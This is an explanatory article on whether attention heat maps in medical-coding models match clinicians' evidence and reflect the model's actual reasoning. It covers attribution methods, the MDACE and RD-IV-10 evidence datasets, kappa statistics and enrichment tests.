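# Testing whether model attention and highlighted text match clinical concepts, and when attention explains a prediction

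## What attention weights are and why they are shown to clinicians

Medical coding assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes to a patient's record. Hospitals need the codes for billing, audit and statistics. Neural networks can propose them from the text of a clinical note, and many also display a heat map of the words given the most weight in their attention step. One published heat map covers part of a discharge summary, which condenses a hospital stay, for a patient with heart disease. A urinary tract infection appears near the end of a list of the patient's other problems. For code 599.0, "urinary tract infection", the shading is darkest over those words.

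Most people who see that display will feel that the model read the note as a human coder would. That impression is justified only if the heat map meets two conditions, and it can meet either one without the other. The shaded words must be ones that clinicians count as evidence, and this must hold across many notes because a single note proves little. They must also be the words that produced the prediction.

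### The codes and the notes

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. The ninth revision, ICD-9, has over 15,000 codes, and the American versions of ICD-10 have more than 140,000 combined. Coders choose among these by reading the record, which is slow and error-prone. Software that suggests codes removes only part of this work, and highlights help further by shortening the search for supporting text. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever reviews a suggestion must still find the passage that supports it, and the record may run to thousands of words.

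Developers also show attention weights to explain predictions, which is more ambitious than using them as a search aid. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* that a decision-support system should be able to explain why it predicted each code. A highlight used as an explanation must reflect how the model made its prediction, while a search aid only has to point to good evidence.

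Most public research on the problem uses MIMIC, a set of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012. *Structured Information Matters* (2025), a paper on coding with knowledge graphs, reports that it contains 52,723 discharge summaries from 41,126 patients, with a median of 1,375 words and 14 codes per summary. Nearly half of the codes occur fewer than six times. MIMIC-III uses ICD-9, which is now obsolete. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to move to the newer MIMIC-IV, which has ICD-10 codes.

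### How attention produces a prediction

A model first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers, its embedding. An encoder then turns the embeddings into a new vector $h_n$ for each position $n$ that also carries information from the surrounding text. In CAML, a coding model introduced by Mullenbach and colleagues, the encoder combines ten adjacent words at a time. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each vector can include information from every other position in the text being processed. The vector at "infection" therefore also reflects the words around it, even though the heat map will shade only "infection".

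The model now has over a thousand vectors and needs a single one from which to predict. It could keep the largest value in each coordinate, and older networks did so. Attention takes a weighted average instead. For a code $\ell$, CAML computes

$$\alpha_{\ell,n}=\frac{\exp(u_\ell^\top h_n)}{\sum_m \exp(u_\ell^\top h_m)},\qquad v_\ell=\sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}h_n,\qquad \hat y_\ell=\sigma(\beta_\ell^\top v_\ell+b_\ell).$$

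Each position $n$ gets a score, which is the product of $h_n$ and a vector $u_\ell$ learned in training. The softmax (the fraction on the left) turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called attention weights. The model then takes the product of the average $v_\ell$ and a second learned vector, $\beta_\ell$, adds an offset $b_\ell$, and converts the result into a probability with the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

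This is called label-wise attention because each code $\ell$ has its own scoring vector $u_\ell$ and therefore its own heat map. Mullenbach and colleagues chose the design because they conjectured that the evidence for a code sits in short snippets, which could be anywhere in the document and differ from code to code. Other attention models have the same structure but get the scoring vector from a different source. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, write it as a general "query", which in a question-answering system would represent the question.

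Later coding models changed the parts around this step. LAAT adds a layer to the scoring, and PLM-ICD combines that scoring with a transformer pre-trained on biomedical text. *CoLa-ICD* (2026) describes how this line of work led to models with cross-attention, a richer interaction between code and text. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) still treats label attention as the representative design, alongside newer language models that generate their supporting evidence as text.

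Ordinary training does not specify where the model should attend. The training loss only compares predicted codes with the codes that human coders assigned, so it does not penalize any placement of the attention weights that produces the right codes.

This example calculates attention weights for the four tokens "ciprofloxacin for urinary infection" (ciprofloxacin is an antibiotic) and the code for urinary tract infection. The numbers are invented, and each vector has two entries instead of the fifty in CAML. The token vectors are (1, 10), (0, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1), with $u=(1,0)$, $\beta=(0,1)$ and $b=-1.5$. The scores are 1, 0, 2 and 3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1, 7.39 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum, 31.19, gives the weights in the table. The weighted average of the vectors is $v=(2.49, 1.75)$, so the probability is $\sigma(1.75-1.5)=0.56$. With a threshold of one half, the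 model assigns the code.

| Token | Score $u^\top h$ | Attention weight $\alpha$ | $\beta^\top h$ | $\alpha\times\beta^\top h$ | Probability if the token is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ciprofloxacin | 1 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| for | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| urinary | 2 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| infection | 3 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The heat map would be darkest on "infection" and almost blank on "ciprofloxacin". But the quantity that enters $\sigma$ is the sum of $\alpha_n\,\beta^\top h_n$ plus the offset, so a token's contribution depends on what its vector holds as well as on its weight. The antibiotic has under a tenth of the attention and supplies half of the total, 0.87 of 1.75. Delete it and the code disappears. Delete "infection" and the probability goes up, because the softmax spreads the freed weight over the remaining tokens, the antibiotic among them.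 (Here each vector depends on its own word alone. With a real encoder, a deletion would change the neighbouring vectors too.)

A code for coronary bypass surgery would apply its own $u$ and $\beta$ to the same four vectors. If all four tokens scored the same, each would get a weight of 0.25. The weights must sum to one even when the note contains no evidence for the code, so every code gets a heat map, including the thousands that the model rejects.

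### Other ways to score a token

Attention weights are one candidate among several feature attribution methods, which give each input token a score for its influence on one prediction.

The gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding measures how fast the prediction would change if the embedding moved slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, computes the gradients for all tokens in one pass, and the length of each gradient vector can serve as the score. Unlike a weight from the final attention layer, the gradient accounts for the whole network, including the encoder. But it describes only the effect of tiny changes. When a probability is already close to one, $\sigma$ is nearly flat, so the gradient can be small even for the word that determined the prediction.

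Input times gradient multiplies each entry of a token's embedding by the matching entry of the gradient. The sum of these products is the token's exact contribution in a linear model, and in a deep network it approximates how the output would change if the token's embedding were set to zero. Edin and colleagues use the length of the product vector as the score, which discards the sign, so a word that counts against a code can score as high as one that counts for it.

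Integrated gradients deals with the flat regions by collecting gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input $X'$, for instance a note made up of blank "mask" tokens, to the real input $X$:

$$(x_n-x'_n)\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial x_n}\big(X'+t(X-X')\big)\,dt.$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the model's output for the code and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The scores for all tokens and entries sum to the difference between the two outputs, $f_\ell(X)-f_\ell(X')$. The scores depend on the choice of baseline, and the integral takes many gradient computations. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) applies the method to intensive care notes so that clinicians can inspect the terms that influenced a predicted risk of death. DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each neuron's activation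 on the input with its activation on a baseline.

The most direct approach is occlusion, which means deleting or masking one token, running the model again and recording how far the prediction falls. The last column of the table shows the results for the toy note. Occlusion can fail when a note repeats information. If the note mentions the infection twice, deleting either mention alone may not change the prediction. Occlusion is also slow because it needs one extra run per token. LIME and KernelSHAP hide random groups of tokens and fit a simple linear model to the results. Edin and colleagues needed about 45 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to explain a single note with them.

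### Plausibility and faithfulness

These methods often disagree, and choosing among them requires some idea of what a good explanation is. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often treated as one: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

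A coder reviewing a suggested code for urinary tract infection might see the phrase "urinary tract infection" highlighted. If removing that phrase makes the code's predicted probability drop sharply, the highlight is both plausible and faithful.

If the shading stays where it is but the model relies on "ciprofloxacin", as in the table, the highlight is just as plausible but no longer faithful. The screen looks the same, and the code may even be correct for this patient. The harm comes when a later patient takes ciprofloxacin for some other infection and has a long-resolved urinary infection in the history. The model proposes the same code, the shading falls on the old diagnosis, and a busy coder accepts the code.

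A highlight on "ciprofloxacin" would have been faithful, because the model relied on the antibiotic, but implausible. The coder would have objected that a prescription is not a diagnosis, which would have exposed the shortcut. A highlight on "driving one month", from the discharge instructions, would have been neither faithful nor plausible, but it would have been unlikely to mislead anyone.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Edin and colleagues see the same danger in medical coding, where convincing highlights could lead coders to accept wrong codes and put patients at risk.

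Attention weights are part of the model's computation rather than a later reconstruction, which gives them a special claim to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs verifying like any other, and researchers have disputed that claim for attention since Jain and Wallace's paper. It needs checking because, as in the toy example, the weights a model used can still point to the wrong word.

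### What developers have inferred from heat maps

The shaded discharge summary at the start comes from *TransICD* (Biswas, Pham and Zhang, 2021), which describes a transformer with label-wise attention for the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-III. The paper shows one 34-word excerpt twice, shaded once for urinary tract infection and once for a coronary artery bypass (code 36.15). For the infection code, the dark words are "urinary tract infection", and for the bypass code, "coronary artery" gets more weight. The paper concludes from this that the model's reasoning is "highly correlated to the features that a human would have looked for" and that it would help clinicians code more reliably.

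They computed no correlation, and no clinician marked the excerpt. They do not say how they chose this summary from the 1,729 in their test set. Even at face value, only half of the example works. "Coronary artery" is part of the phrase "coronary artery disease", which is a reason to perform a bypass, not a record that a surgeon performed one, so a coder could not bill the operation on those words. For the infection code, "ciprofloxacin", which had given the patient a rash, appears two words before the shaded phrase. The encoder may have mixed the drug's name into the vectors that received the weight, and the shading would not show this.

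The same kind of inference still appears in published work. *Structured Information Matters* shows two notes with phrases shaded for arterial catheterization, describes the notes as not cherry-picked, and says that they "strongly demonstrate" high-quality explanations. But the shaded phrases in the second note include "a right IJ was placed", which the paper assigns to central venous catheterization, a procedure with a different code. Biswas and colleagues had reported that their model often confused arterial with venous catheterization. A highlight on the wrong catheter could accurately reflect that confusion in a model, but it is poor evidence for the arterial code.

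*Cross-modal triage network* (2026), on chest X-rays, prefers attention maps to a gradient-based method, arguing that the gradient maps do not reflect the model's decision pathway. That argument is about faithfulness, but the paper's audit measures plausibility, because a radiologist grades 116 attention maps by how closely the bright spot matches the location of the real abnormality.

Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to rate CAML's snippets against those of other methods, which is more than most studies have done. Edin and colleagues reviewed the coding literature in 2024 and found that most studies had used attention weights without comparing them to any alternative, and that none had assessed faithfulness.

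### What a real test would need

To test plausibility, clinicians or coders have to mark the evidence in a sample of notes without seeing the model's highlights. Researchers can then measure how much the highlights overlap with the marked evidence and compare that with the overlap for random highlights. They also have to train the model several times from different seeds, since the heat map may change from one training run to the next. Edin and colleagues did roughly this, using marked evidence in 61 test notes, ten seeds for each training method and randomly generated scores as a baseline.

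Faithfulness should be tested without human judgment. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should be faithful too. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would perform better with that system, even though none of the highlights would reflect how it reached its output.

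The remaining test is to change the input. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the highlighted tokens are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens are kept, and it should be small. In the toy note, highlighting "infection" fails on both measures. Removing the word raises the probability from 0.56 to 0.83, and keeping only that word lowers it to 0.38. Highlighting "ciprofloxacin" passes on both, because the probability falls to 0.37 when the word is removed and rises to nearly 1 when only that word is kept.

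Such measures are still proxies. Edin and colleagues could not check directly which words their models relied on, because that would have required the perfect attribution method they were trying to build. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, notes that proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, for a particular model and task or even a particular kind of input.

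## How clinicians' judgements are collected

To test whether highlights are plausible, researchers need a record of what clinicians count as evidence. They can get one in three ways. Clinicians or coders can mark the evidence for each code without seeing any model's output. Researchers can link phrases in the note to a medical terminology and treat every phrase that names the right condition as evidence. Or they can show clinicians a highlight and ask them to rate it.

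Marking spans is slow and expensive, but a program can then score any number of models and seeds against them, counting both the evidence that a highlight missed and the extra words that it included. However, the spans cover only the codes that the annotators assigned. The highlights most likely to mislead a coder are those for wrongly predicted codes, and Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anatomy of Evidence* that these are hard to score because the note has no marked evidence for them.

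Linking finds explicit mentions of a condition thoroughly but misses evidence that does not name it. Clinicians who rate highlights can accept any valid passage, including one that no annotator thought to mark. But ratings do not show what the highlights left out, and clinicians have to repeat them for every new model. All of these methods test whether highlights are plausible to clinicians, not whether they are faithful to how the model made its prediction.

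### Two datasets of marked evidence

Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) released *MDACE*, the first public dataset of evidence for medical codes. The 61 test notes in Edin and colleagues' study come from it. Four professional coders, in two teams of two, annotated hospital stays from MIMIC-III. The Inpatient team, which coded as if for the hospital's bill, covered 302 stays. The Profee team, named after the professional fees that doctors charge, covered 52 of the same stays.

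Coders normally look for enough evidence to justify a code and ignore equally good evidence they find later. The Inpatient team worked this way, marking "sufficient" evidence. Cheng and colleagues asked the Profee team for "complete" evidence, meaning every passage that supports a code. Inpatient coders marked an average of 13 spans for 11 codes per stay (about 1.2 spans per code), and Profee coders marked 107 spans for 31 codes (about 3.4 per code).

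Both teams coded each stay from scratch in ICD-10, and software translated the results into ICD-9. The coders could consult the original codes, but the Inpatient team confirmed only 2,370 of the 5,250 (45%). Some of the unconfirmed codes were for procedures whose operative notes are missing from MIMIC-III. Cheng and colleagues also suspect that coding rules had changed since the original coding, but could not verify this.

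Li and colleagues worked in the opposite order when they built RD-IV-10 from MIMIC-IV. Their annotators received each discharge summary together with its assigned ICD-10 codes and highlighted all the text that supported each code. One annotator, with a bachelor's degree in medicine, marked all 150 summaries. A second, with a master's degree in medicine, checked the work by marking some of the codes in 13 of them. Li and colleagues give these figures for the two datasets:

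| | MDACE | RD-IV-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 354 | 150 |
| Codes per document | 11.57 | 14.82 |
| Spans per document | 14.10 | 35.94 |
| Tokens per span | 2.13 | 5.44 |
| Overlap with the original codes, full set | 37.00% | 93.15% |
| Overlap with the original codes, 50 most frequent | 14.59% | 83.88% |

The last two rows look like a verdict on quality, but they mostly reflect the procedure. The RD-IV-10 annotators did not choose any codes, so their overlap with the original ones would have been 100% if they had found evidence for every code. They found none for some codes, and Li and colleagues blame this mainly on errors by the original coders. For MDACE, the overlap measures how far two groups of coders, working years apart, agreed on the codes themselves. (The 37% is an average over documents, which may be why it is lower than the 45% that Cheng and colleagues got by pooling all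 Inpatient codes.)

The low overlap does cause a practical problem, because models trained on the original MIMIC-III codes are then tested on MDACE's. When Li and colleagues took the eight codes predicted most confidently by PLM-ICD, the transformer model described earlier, 78% were correct by the original labels and 55% by MDACE's.

Different instructions also explain much of the gap in spans per document. MDACE's 354 documents consist of 302 Inpatient stays and 52 Profee stays. In discharge summaries alone, the Inpatient team marked about 11 spans per stay and the Profee team about 30, close to RD-IV-10's 36. Spans are longer in RD-IV-10 because its guidelines allowed whole sentences.

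Both datasets contain mistakes. Cheng and colleagues found that their coders sometimes dropped modifiers, marking "effusions" where the note had "bilateral pleural effusions". Their annotation tool also could not join separate pieces of text into one span. In RD-IV-10, the published examples for code Z79.01, long-term use of anticoagulants, include "aspirin" and "Plavix". Both are antiplatelet drugs, and the American version of ICD-10 has other codes for their long-term use. A professional coder would probably have caught this error, which would lower the score of a model that correctly ignored the aspirin.

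### When the coder marks one mention and the model highlights another

Suppose a discharge summary lists "hypertension" under past medical history and again among the discharge diagnoses. A coder who marks only enough evidence to support the code marks the first mention, while the model highlights the second. A program that compares positions finds no token in common, so the model gets the same score as if it had highlighted the admission date. If the model highlights both mentions, it covers everything the coder marked, but half of what it highlighted counts as an error.

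The MDACE coders differed in the same way. For cardiac arrest (I46.9), one marked "Asystole" in the discharge summary and another marked "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note, and both terms justify the code.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also score highlights by their wording, wherever the words occur. This raised one attention model's F1 from 36 to 48 out of 100. F1 combines the share of highlighted tokens that are correct with the share of marked tokens that are found. Under this scoring, the second "hypertension" counts as a match, but "asystole" still does not. It also creates false matches, since "hr" can mean heart rate in one place and hour in another.

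Beckh and colleagues took two models tested on MDACE and collected the cases in which the highlight shared no token position with the marked evidence. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, then compared the highlight with the evidence by eye. The highlight matched the evidence in meaning in 46% of these cases for one model and 53% for the other. So in a large share of the cases scored as total failures on MDACE, the highlight is a second valid mention or the same finding in other words.

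Complete marking, which aims to put every valid mention in the reference, may not solve the problem in practice. Beckh and colleagues found 118 notes that both MDACE teams had annotated, with 331 codes in common. For only 55 of those codes was the sufficient evidence a strict subset of the complete evidence. That count may exclude codes for which the two teams marked exactly the same words, so the true share could be higher than one in six. Still, Cheng and colleagues themselves doubt that the Profee coders found everything, given how many notes some stays contain.

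### What the marked evidence looks like

Most marked spans in MDACE are about two tokens long. In discharge summaries, Inpatient evidence sits mostly near the beginning and the end, and Profee evidence shows no clear pattern. Beckh and colleagues had expected sufficient evidence to cluster early in the document instead, because people read from the top and stop when they have enough.

They also compared the marked words with each code's official description. For a few codes, such as "snoring" and "pericardial effusion", the two overlap strongly, and a simple text search could find the evidence. For most codes, there is almost no overlap. One example is the bypass code 36.15, for which the TransICD heat map had shaded "coronary artery". An MDACE coder marked "left internal mammary artery to left anterior descending artery", which describes the operation by naming the two vessels that the surgeon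 connected.

The wording of evidence varies more for some codes than for others. Beckh and colleagues counted 133 spans for hypertension (I10) but only eight distinct wordings, among them "HTN" and "hypertensive". For a history of nicotine dependence (Z87.891), they counted 20 spans and 19 wordings. One is "the distant past", taken from a sentence about a patient who used to smoke, and the phrase alone doesn't indicate nicotine dependence. The coder may have marked the smoking separately, but MDACE has no way to link the two spans, so a model could get credit for highlighting "the distant past" without highlighting any mention of tobacco.

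Drugs are harder to classify. Beckh and colleagues saw models highlight "acyclovir" along with "shingles", and "ACE", part of the name of a class of blood-pressure drugs, along with "hypertension". They doubt that a drug should count as the main evidence, since doctors prescribe the same drug for different conditions and often only after making the diagnosis. Li and colleagues, however, count medications as supporting evidence in RD-IV-10. The ciprofloxacin in the earlier toy example could therefore be correct evidence under one set of guidelines and an error under another.

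### Linking text to SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology in which each concept has one identifier and many possible wordings. Entity linking finds phrases in a text and matches them to these concepts. For example, "Type 2 diabetes", "T2DM" and "Diabetes II" all match the same concept. A published mapping connects that concept to ICD-10 code E11.9, so every phrase matched to the concept counts as evidence for the code.

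Li and colleagues tested this kind of reference with the SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge dataset, which covers 272 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and 6,624 distinct concepts. They had included 64 of those summaries in RD-IV-10, so they could compare the linked phrases with the evidence their annotators had marked. The match was poor, with an F1 of 10.3 for exact spans and 6.3 for tokens.

Part of the mismatch comes from translating between the two systems. In one summary, the linked data assign every mention of "fall" to R29.6, repeated falls, while the hospital's coders used W01.0XXA, a fall on the same level from slipping or tripping. The phrase is the same and the evidence is good, but the comparison counts it as wrong because the codes differ. Li and colleagues therefore think the score understates the value of linked phrases.

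Even with a better mapping, linking can show whether a highlight falls on a name for the condition, but not whether it falls on a drug, a laboratory value or a description of an operation that would lead a clinician to the same code. A linked phrase may also be negated, as in "no evidence of pneumonia", or refer to the patient's mother. Linked concepts are therefore most useful for codes like hypertension, where the evidence is nearly always one of a few names.

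### Ratings of finished highlights

Mullenbach and colleagues asked one physician to judge highlights for a random sample of 100 codes predicted on the MIMIC-III test set. For each code, the physician saw one snippet from each of four methods, without the methods' names. Each snippet was the four-word phrase that its method scored highest, with five words of context on each side. The physician selected all the snippets that adequately explained the code and could mark some of them as highly informative.

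One method used CAML's attention weights to choose a phrase. Another used no predictions and chose the phrase most similar to the code's official description. The third used logistic regression, which learns a coefficient for each word, and chose the phrase whose coefficients had the largest sum. The fourth used an ordinary convolutional network (CNN), which keeps only the largest value in each coordinate, and chose the phrase that supplied the most important of those values.

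| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (CAML) | 46 | 22 |
| Code-description matching | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| CNN | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues conclude that attention finds meaningful explanations, and stress that it got the most "highly informative" ratings. But attention did no better overall than description matching, which is a text search. The paper does not make clear whether the count of "informative" ratings includes the "highly informative" ones. The two methods tie at 68 if the counts are separate, and description matching leads by 48 to 46 if the first includes the second. With only 100 codes, neither result is enough to rank the two methods.

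The text search had an advantage that Mullenbach and colleagues call "unfair", because they left out the note-code pairs for which it found no matching phrase, about 12% of those in the test set. The result still shows that a clinician can rate a snippet as informative when it doesn't explain a model's prediction. The text search uses no trained model, so its snippets cannot explain how any model reached a prediction, but the physician found them about as informative as CAML's.

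Individual examples are just as mixed. For an aneurysm of a visceral artery, attention and logistic regression highlighted the same phrase. For systolic heart failure, attention highlighted a passage about leaking heart valves, which the physician did not select, while logistic regression highlighted "systolic dysfunction", which the physician rated "highly informative".

In a much larger study, the ratings depended heavily on who gave them. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, collected two snippets of the same length for each of 3,813 predicted codes. One came from a transformer's attention weights. The other came from distillation, which trains simple linear models to imitate the transformer's predictions and uses their coefficients as the explanation. Two annotators without coding experience and six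 certified coders rated the snippets as highly informative, informative or irrelevant, without knowing which method had produced them.

The lay annotators found 80% of the attention snippets at least informative, and the coders found 62% so. For distillation, the figures were 57% for the lay annotators and 9% for the coders. Both groups preferred attention, but a developer who had asked only the lay annotators would have concluded that distillation works more than half the time. The groups also disagreed about individual snippets. Of the attention snippets that at least one group called highly informative, only 39% got that rating from both.

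### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters who label highlights at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the share of items on which two raters agree. Let $p_e$ be the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall proportion of "relevant" labels but handed them out at random. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of one means perfect agreement, zero means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, clinicians A and B judge 100 highlights in two studies.

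| | Both "relevant" | Only A | Only B | Both "irrelevant" | $p_o$ | $p_e$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Study 2 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.22 |

The two clinicians agree on 80% of the highlights in both studies. In the first study, each clinician calls half of the highlights relevant, so chance agreement is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.50$. In the second, each calls 85% relevant, so chance agreement is $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$, only slightly below the observed 80%.

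Real data show the same effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians graded answers written by five language models. They agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, but the average kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The gap between agreement and kappa was widest for the two models that were seldom correct. Kappa can still be high when a category is rare. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges reached a kappa of 0.88 on a type of fault that appeared in under 5% of their judgements.

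Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. It uses the same formula, but $p_o$ becomes the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all items, and $p_e$ comes from the pooled frequency of each label. Suppose four clinicians judge four highlights, and 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them call the highlights "relevant", in order. All six pairs of clinicians agree on the first highlight, three on the second, two on the third and three on the fourth, so $p_o=(1+0.5+0.33+0.5)/4=0.58$. "Relevant" makes up 10 of the 16 labels, which gives $p_e=0.625^2+0.375^2=0.53$ and a kappa of 0.11.

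Krippendorff's alpha works similarly and can handle spans that carry several codes, so Cheng and colleagues preferred it. On their data it equals Fleiss' kappa to two decimal places.

A popular guideline calls kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026) applies it to experts' rankings of models' health advice, and most of the paper's kappa values fall in that range. But the paper counts two experts as agreeing whenever their ranks differ by no more than one, which is an easier test than choosing the same rank, and readers can't tell this from the word "substantial".

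### How far annotators agree

Before the main work on MDACE began, the two coders in each team annotated the same three charts independently. Alpha was 0.53 for the Inpatient team and 0.24 for the Profee team. The coders then discussed their disagreements, and a supervisor settled any that remained. Alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96.

Later work tends to repeat the second pair of numbers. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which uses MDACE to evaluate a coding system, cites only 0.97 and 0.96 and describes agreement as high. It states that these values were calculated after adjudication, which means they don't measure how closely two coders would agree on a new chart.

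The rise in agreement after discussion suggests that most of the disagreements were not about medicine. Coders had marked the same finding in different places, or had differed over optional codes for symptoms and external causes, and they could accept each other's choices once they talked. One Profee coder was also inexperienced and gave a traumatic nerve palsy the wrong code. Scoring a model automatically against the marked spans involves no such discussion, so the relevant level of agreement is closer to the 0.53 measured beforehand.

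For RD-IV-10, Li and colleagues report overlap instead of kappa. Token F1 between the two annotators was 53 and span F1 was 32, so they agreed more on which words mattered than on where a span should start and end. The second annotator marked 80% of the main annotator's tokens, but the main annotator marked only 44% of the second's. The main annotator therefore marked fewer tokens. Because the dataset consists of that annotator's spans, it probably misses some valid evidence, although it was meant to include all of it.

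That F1 is roughly comparable to a kappa, because the formula for kappa reduces almost exactly to F1 when nearly all tokens are unmarked, as they are for any single code in a 1,700-word summary. Agreement on tokens in RD-IV-10 is therefore about 0.5 after correcting for chance, although this estimate is based on only some of the codes in 13 documents.

Raters of finished explanations can agree far less. The counts in Kim and colleagues imply a kappa of about 0.30 between coders and lay annotators on which attention snippets were highly informative. Differences in expertise could explain that, but not the results in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, November 2026). The models in this study predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care measurements. Four board-certified specialists, each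 with at least ten years of experience, compared two explanations for each of 50 patients. A language model wrote both explanations, one based on the paper's new method and the other on integrated gradients.

The specialists judged which explanation identified clinical concepts better, which was more useful for deciding what to do next, and which represented its source analysis more faithfully. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.04 for concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness. They also differed greatly in how often they declared ties. On faithfulness, one specialist declared 45 ties in 50 comparisons and another declared none.

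Yeo and colleagues argue that ties and borderline cases explain much of this, and they note that when two specialists both had a preference on concepts, they agreed 68% of the time. However, chance alone would produce agreement in roughly 65% of cases, because each specialist chose the new method in between 60% and 91% of the cases where they had a preference.

Clinicians can agree much more closely on other tasks. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians independently rated 40 attempts by AI agents at interactive clinical tasks on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model they were rating. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.82. The study set reference points for judging the attempts in advance, and the attempts probably differed more in quality than two fluent explanations of the same patient do. Agreement also depends on what clinicians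 are asked to judge. The physicians who graded the German answers agreed moderately well on which were correct but reached an alpha of only 0.21 on question difficulty.

### What disagreement does to an alignment score

The most direct effect of disagreement between annotators is to lower the score that a good model is likely to reach. The second RD-IV-10 annotator would have a token F1 of 53 and a span F1 of 32 if scored as a model against the first. A model with a token F1 of 50 would therefore be close to a second medically trained reader, and it would be wrong to describe it as halfway to the goal. A model can exceed the second annotator's scores without finding better evidence, because training on one annotator's spans can teach it that person's habits.

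Disagreement also shrinks the measured differences between models. Suppose the evidence for every code appears in two equally good places, and the coder marks one of them at random. A model that always highlights one valid mention will match the coder 50% of the time. A weaker model that finds a valid mention for only 60% of codes will match 30% of the time. The real gap of 40 points is measured as 20, so researchers need more notes to detect it.

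When clinicians disagree at random, the better model still comes out ahead over enough cases. This is how the specialists in Yeo and colleagues' study could favour the new method on concepts by 39 majority votes to 4, with 7 ties, while hardly agreeing on individual patients. The votes are reasonable evidence of a general preference but poor evidence about any one explanation. However, much of the new method's advantage came from short clinical labels that a language model had written for its concepts. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and had another language model judge the pairs, the new method won 24 comparisons and lost 23.

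Systematic disagreement is worse, because it can change which model scores higher. A model that highlights diagnoses and the drugs prescribed for them would probably score lower than one that highlights only diagnoses on MDACE, where the extra words count as errors. It could score higher on RD-IV-10, where the annotators marked medications as evidence. Annotating more notes under either set of guidelines would make each result more certain but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

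## Statistical tests for agreement beyond chance

Even if annotators agreed perfectly, some of a model's highlights would fall on evidence by chance. Suppose a discharge summary has 1,500 tokens, about the average in MIMIC-III, and a coder has marked 30 of them as evidence for one code, in six spans of five tokens. The model highlights the 20 tokens with the most attention, four of which the coder also marked. Evidence makes up 20% of the highlighted tokens but only 2% of the note, so it is ten times as common in the highlight as in the note overall.

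A significance test starts with a null hypothesis, which defines exactly what chance agreement means. The test then calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a p-value below 0.05 significant. The choice of null hypothesis strongly affects the p-value here, since the same four hits have a p-value of 0.0005 under one null hypothesis and 0.04 under another.

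### Counting hits among the top tokens

The null hypothesis of the enrichment test, also called the hypergeometric test, is that the model picked its 20 tokens blindly, with every set of 20 equally likely. If the note has $N$ tokens, of which $K$ are evidence and $n$ are highlighted, the chance of at least $k$ hits is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

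Picking tokens at random would produce 0.4 hits on average and four or more hits in about one of every 2,000 notes, so the p-value is 0.0005. The simpler binomial formula, which lets the model pick the same token twice, gives 0.0006. The test needs no simulation, and researchers often use it to compare a short list with a category. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) applies it to the overlap between the neurons that respond most to a concept in speech and those that respond most to it in text.

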